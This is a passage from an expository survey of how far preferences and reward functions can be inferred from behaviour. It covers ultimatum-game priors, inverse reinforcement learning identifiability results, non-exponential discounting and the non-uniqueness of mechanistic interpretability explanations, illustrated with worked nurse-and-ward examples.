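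The ultimatum game has this form, but Falk and colleagues found that responders treated the same offer differently when the proposer's alternatives changed, which counts against using the test there. Removing some of the proposer's possible offers may change how often responders refuse the remaining ones, so a failed test would not show whether the theory was wrong about the proposer's errors or about the responder's preferences.

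A model can also combine players' errors with their beliefs about other players. In *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer let players differ both in how strongly they respond to payoffs and in how strongly they think others do. In one version, everybody underestimates how strongly the others respond to payoffs. A player's poor choice may then come from her own carelessness, or from a careful calculation based on the belief that everyone else is careless.

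### Priors and averaging

Clifton is mainly concerned with conflict involving AI systems, where one side might wrongly conclude that the other is bluffing. To reduce this danger, Clifton suggests that designers choose a system's priors about other agents carefully and make sure it considers all the models that fit the data, not just one or a few.

Averaging over models does protect the proposer from one mistake, which is acting only on the more probable candidate. Suppose he gives the reputation candidate a probability of 60%. If he acts on that candidate alone, he offers 0.05, and his expected payoff by his own probabilities is only 0.57. If he averages over both candidates, he offers 0.15 and expects 0.85. Averaging leads him to the better offer at any probability between 50% and 89.5%.

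Averaging over both candidates does not protect the proposer in Clifton's example at 90%. He already does this correctly and makes the losing offer because of his prior, so only the other remedy would help in that example.

A wider class of models can help as well. Suppose he considers every combination of non-negative F and I that adds up to 0.20, and thinks all values of F from 0 to 0.20 are equally likely. An offer of 0.05 would then succeed only a quarter of the time and be worth about 0.24 to him, while an offer of 0.15 would be worth about 0.64. His best choice is to offer 0.20, which every candidate accepts, and keep 0.80. This is less than the 0.85 he could have had from either of the original two, but he no longer risks a refusal.

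Even that offer depends on the class. If a reputation for refusing drives away future partners, the value of I could be negative. A responder with an F of 0.25 and an I of −0.05 also has a threshold of 0.20 in the record, but she would refuse 0.20 in a one-shot game.

A proposer can't get a careful prior from the responder's own record, but he might get one from experiments on other people. Suppose researchers took 100 people who had refused a low offer in public and made them the same offer in private, and 40 refused again. A proposer with no other information could then reasonably put 60% on the reputation candidate, and he would make the higher offer. But the responder he faces may be unlike the people in the experiment, and if she is, he can't learn that from her record.

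The proposer's prior also doesn't need to be as accurate if he counts everything he could lose by being wrong. In Clifton's example, he loses only the pot if his offer is refused, but in a conflict he may lose far more. If a refusal also does damage worth ten times the pot, the low offer is worth 0.95π − 10(1 − π), which exceeds 0.85 only if π is above about 99.1%. A proposer who puts π at 90% would now make the higher offer, and his mistaken prior would do no harm. One who puts it at 99.5% would still make the low offer.

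Clifton acknowledges that a realistic agent may not be able to average over every model that fits. When several players all have beliefs about each other, there may be far too many models to consider, so the agent has to leave some out. Leaving a model out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. An agent that leaves out the fairness model to save time will offer 0.05, however much damage a refusal would do.

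## What can still be recovered, and from which data, 2021 to 2026

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer who knows nothing about how a person plans cannot rule out any reward function. Much of the theory since 2021 is therefore about how much an observer who knows how a person plans can learn about the reward function from the person's behaviour. This depends on the environment in which the observer watches the person and on how the observer intends to use the reward function.

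### Every reward that fits

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent who wants high rewards but also gains something from varying her choices. When she takes action a in state s, she receives

f(s, a) − λ log π(a | s).

Here f is the reward function, π(a | s) is the probability with which she takes that action, and λ is a positive number. The second term is larger for rarer actions, so it pays her to try everything sometimes. This is *entropy regularisation*, and it leads to noisy choices of the logit kind:

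π(a | s) = exp{[f(s, a) + γ E V(s′) − V(s)] / λ}.

V(s) is the discounted total she can expect from state s onwards, s′ is the next state, E is the average over what that state might be, and γ is her discount factor. The observer knows λ, γ and how actions lead to new states, and a long enough record tells him π. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E V(s′).

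The only unknown on the right is V, and Cao and colleagues prove that every function V gives rewards that fit the observed behaviour. Suppose the observer chooses any V and calculates f from the formula. The reward for an action plus its discounted future value is then λ log π(a | s) + V(s). For this kind of agent, the value of a state is λ times the logarithm of a sum over actions, in which each term is e raised to that total divided by λ. Because the probabilities π(a | s) add up to 1, the sum is e raised to V(s)/λ, and the value of the state is V(s). The chosen V is therefore the true value function for the rewards f, and an agent with those rewards would behave exactly as observed.

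With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. An analyst can therefore choose one number, V, freely for each state. The terms in V are the ones that Rust added to utilities in 1994 without changing anyone's choices.

Suppose a nurse chooses each week whether to work in ward 1 or ward 2 the following week. Her λ is 1, her discount factor is 0.9, and she picks each ward half the time. The obvious explanation is that she does not care where she works, but setting V(1) = 10 and V(2) = 0 gives another explanation for the same choices.

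| Move | Change in reward, V(s) − 0.9 V(s′) | Reward if she does not care | Reward in the second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 10 − 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 10 − 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 − 9 | 0 | −9 |
| 2 to 2 | 0 − 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second set of rewards gives her 1 for each week she stays in ward 1, 10 when she leaves it and −9 when she returns. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 a week for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the same as the reward for leaving, so these rewards give her no reason to prefer one ward to the other. Whatever she does from ward 1 onwards, they add exactly 10 to her discounted total.

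Cao and colleagues point out that a popular family of methods in effect treats V as constant, as if the person ignored the future. In the nurse's case, this normalisation selects the first explanation, although nothing she did supports treating V as constant.

### A second discount factor

Suppose another nurse has the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5. For the deposit to leave her behaviour unchanged too, some V would have to produce the same four changes at this discount factor. The change for staying in ward 1 requires V(1) − 0.5 V(1) = 1, so V(1) is 2. The change for staying in ward 2 requires V(2) to be 0. With these values, the reward for moving from ward 1 to ward 2 would rise by 2 instead of 10, and the reward for moving back would fall by 1 instead of 9, so no V produces all four changes.

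Comparing the two nurses therefore distinguishes the explanations. If neither cares about the wards, both pick each ward half the time. Under the deposit explanation, the second nurse values the endless interest at only 2, so she takes the 10 and chooses ward 1 in 1.8% of her weeks.

Cao and colleagues prove that two agents with the same rewards are enough to identify those rewards up to a constant, provided that their discount factors or environments differ sufficiently. They give an exact condition. The pair fails if some non-constant V for one agent changes the rewards in the same way as some non-constant V for the other. (Amin and Singh, who assumed optimal choices without noise, could recover rewards only up to a change of scale as well.)

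The theorem requires the observer to know both nurses' discount factors and that the nurses want the same things, though in the factory example choices alone could not even show whether people looked ahead. Changing one nurse's circumstances may work better. If her contract has a 4 in 9 chance of ending after each week, and her life afterwards does not depend on her last ward, a discount factor of 0.9 works like one of 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5. The observer still has to know the original 0.9.

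The difference must also be large enough to detect. With a discount factor of 0.89, a nurse with the deposit rewards would choose ward 1 in 47.5% of weeks, and the observer would need about 4,100 choices to raise the odds on the deposit by a factor of 171, as in the earlier example of weak identifiability. With a discount factor of 0.5, he would need about nine choices. Cao and colleagues make the same point using linear algebra. The equations for V may have a unique solution that is very sensitive to small errors in the estimated probabilities.

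### Environments that reveal more

The nurses in this example keep choosing forever. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Kuno Kim and colleagues, studies agents who stop after a known number of choices and has more hopeful results. When a nurse makes her last choice, she has no future rewards to consider. If she does not care about the wards, she still picks each half the time. With the deposit rewards, she leaves ward 1 with a probability of 99.99%, because leaving earns a reward of 10 and staying earns a reward of 1.

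An observer who watches many such nurses make their last two choices can recover all four rewards up to a constant. The last choice shows how the rewards for the two moves out of each ward compare. The choice before it also depends on how much better it is to begin the final week in one ward than in the other, so the observer can use it to compare the rewards in ward 1 with those in ward 2.

This result is compatible with Magnac and Thesmar's finding that a known last period does not help, because their model lets utilities differ from one period to the next, while Kim and colleagues assume that rewards stay the same. The observer must also know what happens at the end. If nurses who finish in ward 1 get their deposit of 10 back a week later, the two explanations once again predict the same behaviour. Cao and colleagues, who extended the result to other final payments and to moves with random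 outcomes, also assume that the observer knows the final payment.

A long enough series of choices does not help in every environment. Suppose the hospital has several day wards and several night wards, and nurses must alternate weekly between day and night. Adding 5 to every reward in the night wards does not change the nurses' choices, because all careers of the same length that start in the same ward include night work in the same weeks. Kim and colleagues call such an environment periodic. They consider environments with a single starting point and no randomness in where each move leads, where every combination of state and action can be reached from every other. Given enough choices, rewards in these environments are identifiable up to a constant exactly when the environment is not periodic.

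A single place where the agent can stay put prevents periodicity, so Kim and colleagues advise neuroscientists studying what mice value to build a maze in which the mouse can remain where it is. Randomness can still make an agent's values impossible to recover. If a hospital assigned wards by lottery regardless of what nurses asked for, their requests would show nothing about how much they liked each ward.

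Another way to recover the rewards is to assume that they depend only on where the nurse is, not on where she goes next. The deposit violates this assumption, since it pays 1 for one move out of ward 1 and 10 for the other. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that the assumption is sufficient when V(s) − γ E V(s′) is independent of the action only if V is constant. The two wards meet this condition. If a nurse picks ward 1 for 60% of her weeks, wherever she is, then 0.9[V(1) − V(2)] must equal ln(0.6/0.4), so a week in ward 1 is worth 0.45 more to her than a week in ward 2.

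The observer can partly test this assumption, which implies that the nurse picks ward 1 equally often from either ward. If she picks it 60% of the time from ward 1 and 30% from ward 2, as a nurse who dislikes moving would, no reward of this kind fits her choices.

Later work has mostly confirmed how much a single environment leaves undetermined. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem from finite lists of states and actions to continuous ones. With a fixed environment and a fixed distribution of starting points, behaviour does not determine the choice of V, or the rewards in situations the agent has no chance of reaching. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the same formula, for policies that change over time, and adds priors about the sparsity and rank of the rewards. *Statistical analysis of Inverse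 Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks a least-squares solution from the rewards that fit and studies how well it can be estimated from a finite record. This gives the estimate a definite target, but the agent's real rewards may be a different solution.

### What the observer wants the reward for

Someone using a model may not need to know which explanation is right. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares the ambiguity that a data source leaves with the ambiguity that a use can tolerate. The data are good enough for a use if all the reward functions they cannot separate lead to the same result in it.

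If the manager wants a program to choose wards for the nurse, using her discount factor of 0.9, he can give it either set of rewards. Either set still works if the lift breaks and half of all attempted transfers fail, as long as the rewards depend on the moves that actually happen, because the deposit still adds 10 to every possible future from ward 1. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that changes of this kind, which they called *potential shaping*, never affect which policies are optimal. But the manager needs to know which explanation is right if he plans to shorten contracts to a week.

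Skalse and colleagues found another ambiguity that appears when rewards depend on the outcome of an action as well as the action itself. Suppose a nurse can volunteer for a shift elsewhere, and the hospital then sends her to the children's ward or to intensive care with equal probability. A shift in her own ward is worth 0.5 to her. Her choices depend only on the average reward from volunteering, so the three candidate reward functions below predict the same behaviour. The last two columns show what happens to the average if the hospital changes the odds.

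| Reward in children's ward | Reward in intensive care | Average at 50% children's ward | Average at 51% | Average at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 1.04 | −0.6 |
| −79 | 81 | 1 | −0.6 | 65 |

At 10%, the second candidate predicts that she will prefer her own ward, and the other two predict that she will prefer to volunteer. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities change, even from 50% to 51%, for any average reward we choose, some reward function fits the old data and gives that average under the new probabilities.

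The last row achieves this only with enormous rewards. If the manager knows that every shift is worth between −10 and 10 to anybody, moving from 50% to 51% can change the average by at most 0.18, and he can safely predict that she will still prefer to volunteer. He could also remove the ambiguity by assuming that the reward depends only on the action, but he would then be assuming that she likes volunteering for its own sake and does not mind where she ends up.

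Observing someone in more than one environment is safer if the environments are chosen well. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same kinds of squares in different layouts. A learner taught only in the first grid can learn rewards that fail in the second, even after unlimited feedback, while teaching in the second recovers rewards that work in both. The result depends on how much the available routes differ. If every route through a grid crosses exactly three grey squares, no choice of route can show what a grey square is worth. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, cites a 2022 proof that learned rewards will transfer to a new environment if the tables of transition probabilities in the old ones are linearly independent, even if the rewards are not fully identifiable.

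In games, too, an observer may try to recover less than the exact rewards. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a leader and a follower, and looks for a reward function that approximately predicts how the follower would respond to the leader's strategies. It assumes that the follower's reward is linear, and shows that observing one fixed pair of strategies can be too little even for this. An observer of the ultimatum game faces the same limit if he only sees the responder answer one offer.

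### Questions that behaviour does not answer

The manager could also ask the nurse to compare moves, much as Manski asked people about their expectations. Skalse and colleagues analyse comparisons between *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions. They assume that the probability of a person picking the better of two trajectories follows the logit rule.

Comparing complete careers does little to tell the nurse's two explanations apart, because the deposit adds 10 to every career that starts in ward 1 and so never changes which of two such careers she prefers. Comparing fragments of careers works much better. The manager can ask whether she would rather spend another week in ward 1 or move to ward 2, if nothing afterwards depended on the choice. She will be indifferent under the first explanation and almost certain to choose the move under the second. Skalse and colleagues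 prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind, between fragments of any length, identify the reward of every possible move.

This result relies on her making mistakes of exactly the assumed kind, because the manager infers how far apart two rewards are from how often she makes mistakes. If she never makes mistakes, the manager may learn only the order of the rewards, as with the shopper's choices between tea, coffee and water. Skalse and colleagues warn that a data source may look less ambiguous only because the assumptions about it are less realistic. In the extreme case, asking her to write down her reward function would leave no ambiguity, but this assumes that she can write it down.

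Combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity if each can distinguish some rewards that the other cannot. Skalse and colleagues found that the most popular sources mostly leave similar ambiguities when all the data comes from one environment, which is another reason to collect data from several.

### When the assumed planner is wrong

All these results require the observer to know how the person turns rewards into choices. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how wrong the observer can be about this and still draw useful conclusions. They consider three common assumptions: that the person always chooses optimally, that her choices follow the entropy-regularised rule, and that they are *Boltzmann-rational*. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses noisily now but evaluates her options as if she would choose perfectly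 from then on.

An observer who assumes that the agent chooses optimally must be exactly right about how she chooses. If he assumes Boltzmann rationality instead, he can still find the policies that would be best for her, as long as she takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If he also wants to rank all the other policies correctly, he can be wrong only about how noisy her choices are. The same is true if he assumes the entropy-regularised rule.

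None of the three is robust to even a small mistake about the discount factor or the environment. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1, when they are opposites. They prove that if the observer's discount factor is even slightly wrong, no error bound below 0.5 can hold for every reward function, unless actions in the environment have no effect on what happens next.

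Suppose the observer thinks the nurse's discount factor is 0.89 when it is 0.9, and he sees her pick each ward half the time. Under his assumption, one solution that fits has V(1) = 1,000 and V(2) = 0. When she is in ward 1, this gives her a reward of 110 for choosing ward 1 and 1,000 for choosing ward 2. When she is in ward 2, the rewards are −890 and 0. A nurse with these rewards and the real discount factor of 0.9 would choose ward 1 more than 99.99% of the time. With V(1) = −1,000, she would almost always choose ward 2.

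This is a worst case, and it disappears if the observer can rule out such large values. If V(1) and V(2) differ by at most 10, the same mistake about the discount factor moves the predicted share for ward 1 no further than 52.5%. Another of Skalse and Abate's theorems concerns small errors in the observed policy. Its proof uses reward functions very close to zero, which they think real agents are unlikely to have. They also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong assumptions about a person's biases led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but better assumptions reduced them. The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee that covers every case, but they don't establish how often an observer will be badly wrong.

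### The gym and the party

People also seem to discount hyperbolically, like the procrastinator with nine days to write a paper. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) ask what an observer can learn about such a person if he knows exactly how she discounts.

In their example, a woman can buy a gym membership, worth −1 to her, and then exercise, worth −16, and enjoy the benefits, worth 30. She can also go home, either before or after buying, for 0. She divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. After buying, exercise is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

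Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways to handle this conflict. A *resolute* person sticks to her first plan and exercises. A *naive* person buys the membership expecting to use it, but then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees that she would not exercise, so she doesn't buy it.

Suppose that instead of a gym, the woman pays 1 to get into a party, which is worth 14 to her, and the hangover is worth −30. Once she has paid, going to the party is worth 14 − 30/2 = −1, the same as exercising was. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would go home, so paying is worth −1 in both cases. She then behaves identically under the two sets of rewards, even if her choices are noisy in the way that Skalse and Abate assume.

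An adviser who wants to help her may think she should discount less steeply, say by a factor of 0.9 per step. By that standard, the gym plan is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9, and he should encourage it. The party plan is worth −1 + 12.6 − 24.3 = −12.7, and he should be glad she stays at home, but he cannot tell from her behaviour which situation she is in.

Skalse and Abate prove that this is typical. A person gives the next step some weight relative to the present. Unless the adviser uses the same relative weight, for any reward function there is another that leads to the same observed behaviour but different advice. The result holds for resolute, naive and sophisticated people whose choices are noisy, in nearly every environment where each episode must end after a limited number of steps. It therefore applies even to an observer who has the right model of the person's bias. He could tell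 the gym from the party by asking her whether she enjoys the activity, or by looking at which one it is, but both use information from outside her choices.

### Looking inside

If the agent is a computer program, an observer can also examine how it works. Armstrong and Mindermann suggested this for their poker player, whose code might show whether she wanted to win or lose. Many modern programs are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons and the strengths of the connections between them. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to find understandable algorithms in such networks.

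In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards for explaining a neural network lead to a single explanation. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. One has two hidden layers of three neurons each and calculates XOR, a function that returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If this network has a single output, it has 18 connections and so 262,144 possible sets of connections. Networks in practical use have far too many to check.

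Researchers usually search for an explanation of a network's behaviour in one of two ways. Some look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that produces the same outputs as the whole, and then work out what its neurons represent. Others start with an algorithm and look for groups of neurons that match its intermediate steps. They test a match by replacing the activity of those neurons with their activity on another input. The match is perfect if the network's output always changes as it would in the algorithm.

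Neither method gave a unique answer. Many circuits in the XOR network reproduced its behaviour without error, and a single circuit had many valid interpretations. When Méloux and colleagues instead started with candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, they tried only two, and both matched perfectly, each in several places.

One circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron is active when at least one input is 1. A researcher can read activity as "yes" to the question "is either input 1?", or as "no" to the question "are both inputs 0?". Under the second reading, the next step of the algorithm must treat the answer the opposite way, so the two reversals cancel, like the minus signs in Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror-image planners. One could argue that both readings describe the same algorithm, but this argument does not apply to explanations that locate the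 calculation in different neurons, because those differ on which parts of the network matter.

Philosophers of science have also argued that several explanations of one thing can be compatible, for example if they describe it at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing only explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. They discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique, since it may be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. They also consider setting stricter standards and requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Their experiments do not show that such standards would fail, or how often rival explanations arise in large networks. Large networks perform many tasks at once, which may constrain the explanation more or less than in a network that only calculates XOR.

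Even without a unique explanation, an observer with access to a program can test it in situations that no record of its behaviour covers. If the raffle buyer were a program, the observer could run a copy of her, tell it that the chance of winning is 0.5, and see what it would pay. He could learn in this way what the program does in any situation he can simulate. But Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knew a person's entire policy and still could not tell what that person wanted. To identify the program's goals, an observer would have to find them among its internal steps, and the tests that Méloux and colleagues examined can accept more than one account of those steps.
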